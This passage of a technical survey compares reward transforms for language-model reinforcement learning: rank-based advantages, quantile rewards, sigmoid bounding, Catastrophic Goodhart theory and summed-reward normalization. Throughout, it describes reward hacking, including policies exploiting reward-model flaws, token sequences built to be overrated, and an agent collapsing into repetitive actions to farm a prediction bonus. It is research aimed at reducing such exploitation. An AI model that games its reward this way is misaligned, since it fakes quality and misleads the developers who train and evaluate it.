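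If each response has one fixed score, the highest-scoring response has the highest win rate against every policy. Using ranks or win rates changes the path and speed of training, but a flexible enough policy trained to convergence still produces that response, even if it is flawed.

A model that compares two responses directly, without scoring each one, can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, so there may be no best response. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) covers this case and uses each response's expected win rate against the current policy as the reward. The natural goal is an equilibrium, meaning a mix of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. *REBEL* (2024) describes an earlier result that training on such win rates leads to an approximate equilibrium. The guarantee in *Self-Play Preference Optimization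 for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, because the latest policy may keep cycling from A to C to B and back to A.

### Ranking against a fixed reference policy

Comparing responses with a fixed opponent gives a fixed objective. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), replace the score R with its quantile under a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training:

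R_q(x, y) = probability that a reference response y′ has R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y)

A response that scores at least as high as 90% of reference responses gets 0.9, however good the trained policy has become.

QRPO maximizes the expected quantile minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Any objective of this form has a known best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_q(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

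Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the average of exp(R/β) over reference responses, which is nearly impossible to estimate from raw scores because rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The quantiles of reference responses, however, are uniform between 0 and 1 if scores are continuous, so Z is the same for every prompt:

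Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With Z known, the equation for π* gives a target for each response's log-probability. Training minimizes the squared error

(R_q − β log Z − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))²

which requires only one scored response at a time and works on responses collected in advance.

The formula also limits how far an exploit can spread. At β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Suppose 0.1% of reference responses exploit a flaw and outscore everything else. Their share under the best policy is about 1%, however high they score. Raw scores impose no such limit, because exp(R/β) keeps growing with R. The protection is weaker for common exploits, and those that make up 10% of reference responses reach 63%. It is also weaker when β is smaller. At β = 0.003, which Matrenok and colleagues also used, the exploits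 that started at 0.1% reach 28%.

A fixed reference also becomes less useful once the policy scores well above it, because most new responses then have quantiles close to 1 and a handful of reference scores are too few to distinguish them. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more improved the results when the training responses came from the reference model itself, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model.

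The QRPO experiments trained 225 models with each of four methods, then compared the best ones by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO reached 50.6% using one training dataset and 49.8% using another. The best alternative, SimPO, which learns from preference pairs, reached 49.2% and 47.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO led by 0.4 points on the first dataset and tied on the second.

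The experiments also compared the methods' length bias, using a reward model trained to resist it. DPO and SimPO, which learn only which of two responses scored higher, still produced policies that favored longer responses. QRPO and REBEL showed little of this bias. REBEL uses raw score differences, so the benefit did not come from ranking. A more likely explanation is that one better-or-worse label per pair discards too much of a good reward model's signal.

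*RRC* (2026) also recommends fixed opponents. It compares win rates among the sampled responses with win rates against "anchor" responses from a reference policy. Anchors can preserve some information about how far apart two responses are, because the two get different rewards only if one beats anchors that the other loses to.

### GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ranking within each group on language models in *GOPO*. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) is GRPO with the standardized scores replaced by advantages assigned by rank, from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. Their argument is that a reward model learns from pairs of responses, so it should be better at telling which response is better than by how much. GOPO therefore ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

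The experiments comparing GOPO with GRPO trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. Each training step used 128 prompts, with 8 responses per prompt. For summarization and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods after the same number of training steps. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the majority decided the comparison.

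The table shows GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures. The "all" columns average over every reported checkpoint, and the "last" columns use only the final one.

| Model | Summarization, all | Summarization, last | Chat, all | Chat, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

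Most individual win rates fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and the full range is 0.46 to 0.62. GOPO's advantage is modest and clearest in summarization with the largest model. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding commas, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

The reward model's scores also rose faster under GOPO. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. In summarization, it took 100 of 200 steps for the largest model and 250 of 500 for the smallest. In chat, it took 125 of 200 steps for the largest model.

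### Faster training or less reward hacking

Some of this speed comes from the size of GOPO's advantages. Standardized advantages have a mean square of 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal. GOPO's have a mean square of

4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for groups of 8 and approaches 1.33 as groups grow. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the squared length of the random part of the gradient grows by the same factor. The KL divergence that a small step adds is roughly proportional to the squared length of the step, and GOPO's runs did move away from the reference model faster. Larger advantages also outweigh the KL penalty more easily if its coefficient stays the same.

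The extra length is unlikely to explain the whole speedup. A factor of 1.71 in squared length is 1.31 in length. If progress were proportional to length, GOPO would need about 76% as many steps, not half. The rest of the speedup could come from the ranks themselves, the weaker relative KL penalty, or both.

*ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks the work of AI agents by tournament, uses a transform that could separate these causes. The transform spaces the ranks evenly and then standardizes them. Without ties, every group of a given size has the same standard deviation of ranks, so dividing by it only shrinks all the advantages by the same factor. In a group of 8, the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53, with the same mean square as GRPO's. The GOPO experiments do not include this control. These experiments also compare the methods at equal numbers of steps, when GOPO has typically moved further. The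 paper's KL budget sets how long the larger models train but does not equalize the two methods.

A higher reward-model score does not show that GOPO reduces reward hacking either. GOPO and GRPO both train on that score, and a policy that exploited the reward model more effectively would also raise it faster. A better test compares quality at equal scores. When GOPO first matched GRPO's final validation reward, GPT-5 preferred its responses to those of the final GRPO model between 50% and 53% of the time. If ranking had mainly filtered out the reward model's errors, GOPO's responses should have been clearly better at the same score. GOPO seems instead to reach about the same quality faster.

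### Contrary evidence from joke writing

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) found in *HumorGen* that ranks did worse than standardized scores. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Ajayi and Mitra had an LLM judge compare the jokes in pairs and converted the results into ratings. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on all 24 jokes, weighting joke i in proportion to exp(Aᵢ).

In an evaluation on 50 headlines, the model trained with standardized ratings scored 1,094 on an Elo-style scale. The model trained with ranks spaced evenly from −1 to +1 scored 955. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means it would lose about 69% of head-to-head comparisons with the first model. The confidence intervals did not overlap. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that ranking discarded useful information about how much better the best jokes were.

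The experiment is weak evidence against GOPO, however, because the weights, exp(Aᵢ), are always positive. Training raised the probability of every joke, and a negative advantage only made the increase smaller. The ranked advantages also had a standard deviation of 0.60, against 1 for the standardized ones, which made the weights more equal, so the best joke counted only 7.4 times as much as the worst. Because the model had previously trained on the top ten jokes for each prompt, more equal weights meant more training on bad jokes. Scaling the ranked advantages to the same standard deviation as the standardized ones would have been a fairer test of discarding reward magnitudes.

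The difference was also absent in a second pair of models, which wrote out their reasoning before each joke. These scored 957 with standardized ratings and 950 with ranks. All four models scored lower after training than before.

### Rare large errors and small consistent ones

Ranking gives the most protection when a few responses are hugely overrated. Suppose 99% of responses have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and the other 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and score 5.0. When each response's expected advantage is weighted by its frequency, the exploits make up 37% of the total positive advantage with mean-centering and 4% with evenly spaced ranks. If the exploits scored 500, their share would approach 100% with mean-centering and stay at 4% with ranks.

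Ranking protects less as the exploit spreads. Even when only 1% of responses use it, its expected advantage is +1.98, so the update makes it more likely. When half of all responses use it, those responses rank above every honest one and receive all the positive weight. Ranking delays this outcome, and the designers might notice the problem or stop training before then.

If the 5.0 is accurate, the change is a loss, because a rare, excellent solution gets 4% of the positive weight instead of 37%.

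Ranking handles small, consistent biases less well. Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 to every long response, half of the policy's responses are long, and they are otherwise equally good. Every long response then beats every short one, so long responses get an average advantage of +1 and short ones −1, as they would if the bias were 10. Standardization gives the same ±1 in a large group, while mean-centering gives ±0.005.

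Real differences in quality reduce the effect of the bias. If these differences give the scores a standard deviation of 0.1, a long response beats a short one only 53% of the time, and the difference between their average advantages falls from 2 to 0.11. A bias can therefore go unnoticed early in training and largely determine the advantages later, when the responses are about equally good.

Near-ties ordered by random noise are less dangerous than a steady bias, but they still add noise to the updates. Under GOPO, the advantages of adjacent ranks in a group of 8 always differ by 0.57, however close their reward-model scores are, so swapping any two neighbors changes their advantages by the same amount. *GRRM* (2026) argues that any wrong ordering misleads GRPO, but with standardized scores the damage depends on the gap, and swapping two nearly equal scores barely changes the update.

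This weakens the argument for GOPO. Some mistakes in the order matter much more than others, though the order may well be the most reliable part of the signal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluating reward models. The usual measure, how often a reward model orders responses correctly, often correlates poorly with the quality of the policy trained with that model. A version that accounts for how much harm each wrong ordering does usually correlates better, though sometimes still weakly.

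*RRC* also argues that the gaps between scores matter, and proves that standardized scores give the right relative updates if the reward model's scores are a linear function of true quality. That assumption rules out the errors that motivate ranking, so the proof does not settle whether to use scores or ranks.

### Win probabilities and ties

A compromise is to replace each whole win or loss with a probability of winning, which the Bradley–Terry formula computes from the score gap. Averaging these probabilities over a response's groupmates gives its estimated win rate. The table applies both versions, with advantages of 4(ŵᵢ − ½), to the earlier groups of eight, one with an exploit and one with scores from 1.00 to 1.07.

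| Response | Whole wins (GOPO) | Win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit, 5.0 | +2 | +1.90 |
| Best honest response, 1.6 | +1.43 | +0.03 |
| Worst honest response, 1.0 | −2 | −0.57 |
| Top near-tie, 1.07 | +2 | +0.04 |
| Bottom near-tie, 1.00 | −2 | −0.04 |

Win probabilities keep the differences between near-tied responses small and still cap the exploit at 2. But the exploit gets 99% of the positive weight in its group, compared with 44% under whole wins, because the gaps between the honest responses are also small. Win probabilities help most when the reward model measures small gaps accurately.

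Ranking needs a rule for exact ties. GOPO's formula gives every response a different rank, so if eight responses have equal scores, a tie-break must assign them values from +2 to −2. The group then produces a full-sized update even though its scores don't favor any response. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks avoids this and, when responses are scored only as right or wrong, keeps the update proportional to ∇p.

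QRPO counts a tie as a full win, so when scores take only two values, the gap between right and wrong responses depends on how often the reference policy solves the prompt. If it does so with probability p, a right response has quantile 1 and a wrong one 1 − p. The difference is 0.05 on a prompt with p = 0.05 and 0.95 on one with p = 0.95. Counting ties as half a win would make the difference ½ on every prompt. Two-valued scores also change the constant Z, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for them.

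### When the reward itself depends on the group

The usual proof that subtracting the mean is harmless assumes that a response does not affect the rewards of the other responses in its group. A win rate within the group breaks this assumption, as does a bonus for differing from the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) works out the consequences.

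Let own(y) be the average reward of a response y, and ext(y) the average total reward of its groupmates when y is in the group. The gradient of the group's average reward weights each response by

own(y) + ext(y)

Mean-centering instead weights it, up to a constant factor, by

own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)

The sign flips because the baseline includes the rewards of the other responses in the group. A response that raises those rewards also raises the baseline, which lowers its own advantage. In effect, the responses compete in a zero-sum tournament.

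This subtraction cancels much or all of a diversity bonus. When two responses differ, both earn the same bonus, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. In groups of 2, the bonus has no effect on GRPO's updates. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's intended weight in groups of 4 and three sevenths in groups of 8, and the fraction stays below half for any group size.

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward for matching the real distribution of answers. The squared error started at 0.20. GRPO with groups of 2 raised it to 0.49 because the model collapsed onto the most common answer, and dividing by the standard deviation did not help. GRPO with groups of 8 lowered the error to 0.18, and plain REINFORCE, whose baseline did not depend on the group, lowered it to 0.13.

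Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it causes in the group's average reward. This lowered the error to 0.08. On open-ended prompts with a reward for quality and diversity, ten responses from the original model contained 4.33 distinct answers on average. After training with groups of 2, the average was 2.65 with GRPO and 4.56 with Team-GRPO. Doubling the weight on diversity made GRPO's responses less diverse.

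Win rates within a group are a special case because one response's win is another's loss. If there are no ties, or ties count as half a win, the win rates always average ½, so subtracting the mean removes only a constant. The designer wants the responses to compete here. Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero, since no response can change the group's average. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the effect of subtracting the mean from Pref-GRPO's win rates as harmless when they are the only reward. If the code adds an ordinary reward, mean-centering in groups of 8 gives the win rate 8/7 of its intended weight relative to that reward. Win rates against fixed reference responses don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the rest of the group.

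## Clipping and bounding rewards

Ranking limits extreme scores by discarding the size of every gap between scores. A milder option is to clip the scores or pass them through a curve that levels off, which limits only the highest scores and leaves ordinary ones almost unchanged.

### Why very high scores are suspect

A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary responses, so a response that scores far above them is usually unlike its training data. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) measured how often such high scores go to wrong answers, using six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a math or coding problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

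This matters when something selects for the highest scores. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means m₊ and m₋ and standard deviations s₊ and s₋, where m₊ > m₋ but s₋ > s₊. If we draw n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, more draws help at first. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

n = exp((m₊ − m₋)² / (2(s₋ − s₊)²))

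When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 draws. Reinforcement learning selects more gradually, but it also favors whatever scores highest.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found a similar weakness in chat. They compared a reward model's predicted chance that a response beats a reference response with a separate language model's verdicts. The two matched fairly well up to a predicted chance of about 0.8, but less well above that. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of a misleadingly high score, in which a long, step-by-step answer reached the 99.8th percentile despite being wrong and ignoring the required format.

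### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can prevent this. It expresses the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the intended quality and X is the reward model's error.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become less likely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

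The proof constructs such a policy. Let F(t) be the original probability of a reward above t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of responses alone. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now scores above t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

With heavy tails, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. For example, if F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, the average reward rises by 15 at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, but the KL divergence is 0.15 at the first threshold and 0.0003 at the second. With the light tail F(t) = e^(−t), a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 at both thresholds.

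If the intended quality V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the original must have almost the same average V, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

A second theorem shows that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty toward zero makes the average intended quality of the best policy grow without limit. Under slightly stronger assumptions, similar results hold for a policy that samples only responses above a reward threshold.

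The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. The favorable theorem assumes that the reward model's error is independent of response quality, V, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Both V and the error are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest rewards go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the reward threshold rises, the average quality of responses above it tends to zero. Yano and colleagues found wrong answers with widely varying scores, which resemble this case, so light tails alone give little assurance that higher rewards mean better responses.

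### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

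Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition math problems and found that the top 20% of its scores fit a normal curve but the rest did not. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) cautions that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether their estimates were stable.

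Samples from an ordinary policy are also a poor guide to the scores a policy can reach after training against the reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce token sequences that Skywork-Reward-V2 overrates. The upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. The reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

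Another experiment used a deliberately heavy-tailed reward, made by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The power transform preserves the order of the responses, so a rank transform would have removed its effect.

A bounded reward rules out the unlimited version of this failure. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, raising the average by δ means moving at least δ of the probability to other responses, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at least 2δ². The bound has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead encourages the failure, because once the average is high, the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by raising the average further, and a few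 responses with extreme rewards are enough to keep the average up.

### Clips, sigmoids and log-sigmoids

The simplest way to bound a reward r is a hard clip, min(r, c). The policy then maximizes its average clipped reward. All responses that score above the ceiling c receive the same reward, so the clipped reward doesn't distinguish good responses from exploits in that range, but both still earn more than any response that scores below c.

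Preference As Reward (PAR), the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a smooth curve. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and M reference responses that score r₁ to r_M, the reward is

(1/M) Σₘ σ(r − rₘ)

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the response to one of the references. PAR therefore maximizes the reward model's estimate of the policy's win rate against a fixed reference policy. The reward approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a higher score always increases it slightly.

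*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses log σ(r − r_ref) instead, where r_ref is the score of a reference response. This is the estimated log-probability that a response is better than the reference, and the policy maximizes its average. The transformed reward has an upper bound of 0 and no lower bound.

Both curves need the reference, because a curve applied to the raw score would be steep or flat depending on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. In tests by Fu and colleagues, an uncentered sigmoid did much worse than PAR, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten.

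The table shows how much reward one extra point of score earns at different distances from the reference.

| Score relative to the reference | Clip at +2 | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
| From 0 to +1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| From +2 to +3 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| From +6 to +7 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

The two curves are almost the same near the top. Below the reference, PAR flattens again and gives little reward for improving a terrible response, while the log-sigmoid rewards that improvement almost in full.

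The curves also treat risk differently. Suppose one style of answer always scores 2 below the reference, while another scores 6 below half the time and equal to it otherwise. The first has the higher mean score and the higher average log-sigmoid, but its average reward under PAR is only 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the second. Above the reference, PAR favors the steadier style. Always scoring 2 above gives a reward of 0.88, while an even mix of 0 and 6 above averages 0.75, despite its higher mean score.

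### PAR in training

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO, whose baseline model is called the critic, to train Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO has no groups to standardize, but the code normalized the advantages across each batch after applying the sigmoid. The reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly.

The table gives results after one pass through the data. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate is adjusted for length, and DeepSeek-V3 judges each response against one from the starting model. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. "Running" statistics are those accumulated during training.

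| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered on the references' 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
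| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained on the raw score degenerated into stringing together impressive technical words. A clip with a ceiling based on the running mean did no better, probably because that ceiling rises with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, and a lower fixed ceiling reduced it more.

Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum almost matched PAR, even though it is linear at any given moment and doesn't flatten any part of the reward range. This suggests that part of PAR's benefit comes from making rewards smaller. Smaller rewards are easier for the critic to predict, and they give the KL penalty more relative weight. PAR shrinks every gap between two scores by at least a factor of four, so an unchanged penalty coefficient counts at least four times as much relative to those gaps. Fu and colleagues found that a larger KL coefficient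 also improved the win rate when they trained on raw scores, but the benchmark comparison doesn't equalize the penalty's relative strength across methods. PAR's curve does seem to help in longer runs. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling and held steady with PAR.

PAR was also compared with raw scores on four models and another dataset, HH-RLHF. In PPO training, the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with raw scores but not with PAR.

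The GRPO runs did standardize rewards within each group, after applying the sigmoid, and PAR made much less difference in them. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward rose. Under PAR, the win rate also fell, but ended at about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores gave a slightly higher final win rate than PAR, 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic that large rewards could destabilize, but the standardization may also explain it.

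### Standardizing after bounding

Let f be any smooth, increasing bounding function, and suppose a group's scores lie close to their mean μ, with standard deviation s. Over such a short stretch f is nearly a straight line:

f(rᵢ) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(rᵢ − μ)

The bounded rewards have a mean of about f(μ) and a standard deviation of about f′(μ)s. Standardizing them gives

f′(μ)(rᵢ − μ) / (f′(μ)s) = (rᵢ − μ)/s

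Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the slope f′(μ), however small it is. This restores the incentive that bounding was supposed to weaken near the ceiling.

If five responses score 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards into the range from 0.9970 to 0.9980. Standardization then gives them advantages of −1.48, −0.67, +0.07, +0.74 and +1.34. Without the sigmoid, the advantages would be −1.41, −0.71, 0, +0.71 and +1.41, so the sigmoid's upper bound barely changes them in this case.

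The next table compares this group with one whose scores run from −0.2 to +0.2, where the sigmoid is steepest. Each entry is the top response's advantage after the sigmoid, and ε is the constant added to the standard deviation.

| Rule after the sigmoid | Group near the reference | Group near +6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | 0.050 | 0.0005 |
| Standardization, ε = 0.000001 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Standardization, ε = 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.046 |
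| Standardization, ε = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.005 |

Mean-centering alone preserves the ceiling's effect, so the group near +6 gets advantages about a hundredth the size of the other group's. A constant added to the denominator preserves this effect only if it is large compared with the spread of the bounded rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a framework default of 10⁻⁶ for this constant. With that value, a group with the same spread in raw scores would have to score about 12 above the reference before the constant halved its advantages.

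The cancellation also holds for groups with widely spread scores near the top of the sigmoid. There σ(z) is close to 1 − e^(−z), so adding the same amount to every score multiplies the gaps between rewards by a common factor, which standardization removes. A policy's advantages would not shrink as its scores climbed from 6 to 10 above the reference.

Bounding before standardization still helps when a group mixes ordinary scores with an extreme one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standardization removes only shifts and changes of scale, so a transformation that is noticeably nonlinear over the group's rewards still affects the advantages. In the earlier group with seven honest responses, suppose the exploit scored 500 and the reference 1.3. Applying a sigmoid before standardizing raises the difference in advantage between the best and worst honest responses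 from 0.004 to 0.87. The exploit's advantage, already at the cap of √(G − 1), falls only from 2.65 to 2.55.

Hard clips behave differently because the reward abruptly becomes constant at the ceiling. If every response in a group scores above the ceiling, all the rewards tie and every advantage is zero, so the ceiling still has its effect after standardization. But if seven of eight responses exceed the ceiling and the last falls 0.01 short, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

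Clipping from below has the same effect. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a chain of reasoning for raising the model's probability of the known answer. It sets the reward to zero if the reasoning does no better than no reasoning, then standardizes the rewards within each group. If only one of eight attempts beats that baseline, its standardized reward is +2.65 regardless of the margin.

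Standardizing before applying the sigmoid doesn't restore a smooth ceiling, because standardizing removes information about how high the group scored overall. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* keeps a different prompt-level weighting by multiplying the advantages after standardization. Here, the multiplier could be the sigmoid's slope at the group's mean score. The simpler fix is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues don't report a PAR run with only mean-centering, which would show how much of GRPO's weaker result comes from the cancellation.

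### What a ceiling costs

If the high scores are accurate, a ceiling removes information about the best responses. PAR gives 0.982 to a response that scores 4 above the reference and 0.9997 to one that scores 8 above, so the policy gains little extra reward for producing the second. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among high-reward responses do the most damage to the trained policy, and that a reward model that orders excellent responses correctly is enough to guide training. It proposes making the reward model more accurate at the top by using written criteria derived from comparing strong responses. A ceiling would lose part of that improvement by shrinking the reward differences between those responses.

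Bounding rewards introduces an error of its own when the true rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

A ceiling also doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward. As with ranks, the highest-scoring response to a prompt still gets the highest reward. Under PAR, an exploit that reliably scores far above the reference gets a reward of nearly 1, while a typical honest response gets 0.5. Small biases near the reference fall on the steepest part of the curve, where PAR doesn't suppress them relative to real differences in quality.

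The sigmoid may also level off too late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions became unreliable once the sigmoid's output exceeded about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 above the reference. At that point the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. A hard clip there would stop rewarding any further increase, including real improvements.

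## Normalizing a sum of several rewards

Many training runs reward several things at once. A math run might pay 1 point for a right answer, a little more for the required format and a little more for brevity. The usual code adds these rewards with fixed weights,

rᵢ = w₁r₁ᵢ + w₂r₂ᵢ + … + w_K r_Kᵢ

and standardizes the total within each group as if it were a single reward. Engineers choose the weights to set how much each reward matters. With mean-centering the weights do exactly that, because the expected update follows the gradient of the weighted sum. With standardization, a reward's influence also depends on whether the other rewards vary within the group.

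### When every response ties on the main reward

Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them earn a bonus λ for using the required format. The mean score is λ/4 and the standard deviation is 0.43λ, so the two responses with the bonus get an advantage of

(λ − λ/4) / (0.43λ) = +1.73

and the other six get −0.58. The coefficient λ has canceled, and a bonus of 0.01 pushes the policy as hard as a bonus of 1. Without the bonus, the group would have been silent.

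A single right answer restores the intended proportions. If one of the other six responses had been right, the standard deviation would have been about 0.33, and the 0.01 bonus would have separated two wrong answers by 0.03 instead of 2.31.

The cancellation therefore matters most in small groups. On a prompt with a success rate of 5%, a very large group almost always contains some right answers, and a bonus of 0.01 gets 1% of the weight of correctness. But 66% of groups of eight contain no right answers. If a quarter of all responses earn the bonus, whether right or wrong, then averaged over groups, the bonus gets about 55% of the weight of correctness in groups of eight and about 3% in groups of 64.

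### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes a severe case of this problem. Its main experiments trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, and success gave a reward of 10. At each step the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a fixed rule scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The model received a bonus of λ = 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. These changes telescope, so the bonuses in an episode add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

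The paper's proposition covers groups in which every attempt fails. An attempt's total reward is C + λsᵢ − pᵢ, where C is the shared task reward, sᵢ the accumulated prediction score and pᵢ the penalties for invalid actions. If the bonus λsᵢ accounts for most of the spread in total reward, λ drops out and the advantage approaches (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ, where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction scores. λ also drops out if the penalties account for most of the spread. It affects the balance between bonus and penalties only when their spreads are similar.

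In practice, the code standardized over all the individual steps in a group's four attempts, up to 200 steps in total. This pooling raises the cap on advantages to about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, the measured advantages had magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. The magnitudes reached 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 in runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, respectively, and all three runs collapsed.

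With the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose to 34% by step 25 and fell to zero by step 85. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models reached zero at steps 30 and 65. A collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, which made its observations almost perfectly predictable. The paper's title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why an agent that minimizes surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. The collapse reinforces itself because fewer successes mean more groups in which only the bonus varies.

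The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate in 140 test games after different kinds of training.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, standardized (mean of three runs) | 44.1% |
| Bonus, standardized | 0.7% |
| Bonus, standardized, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Bonus, mean-centered | 52.9% |
| No bonus, mean-centered | 57.9% |

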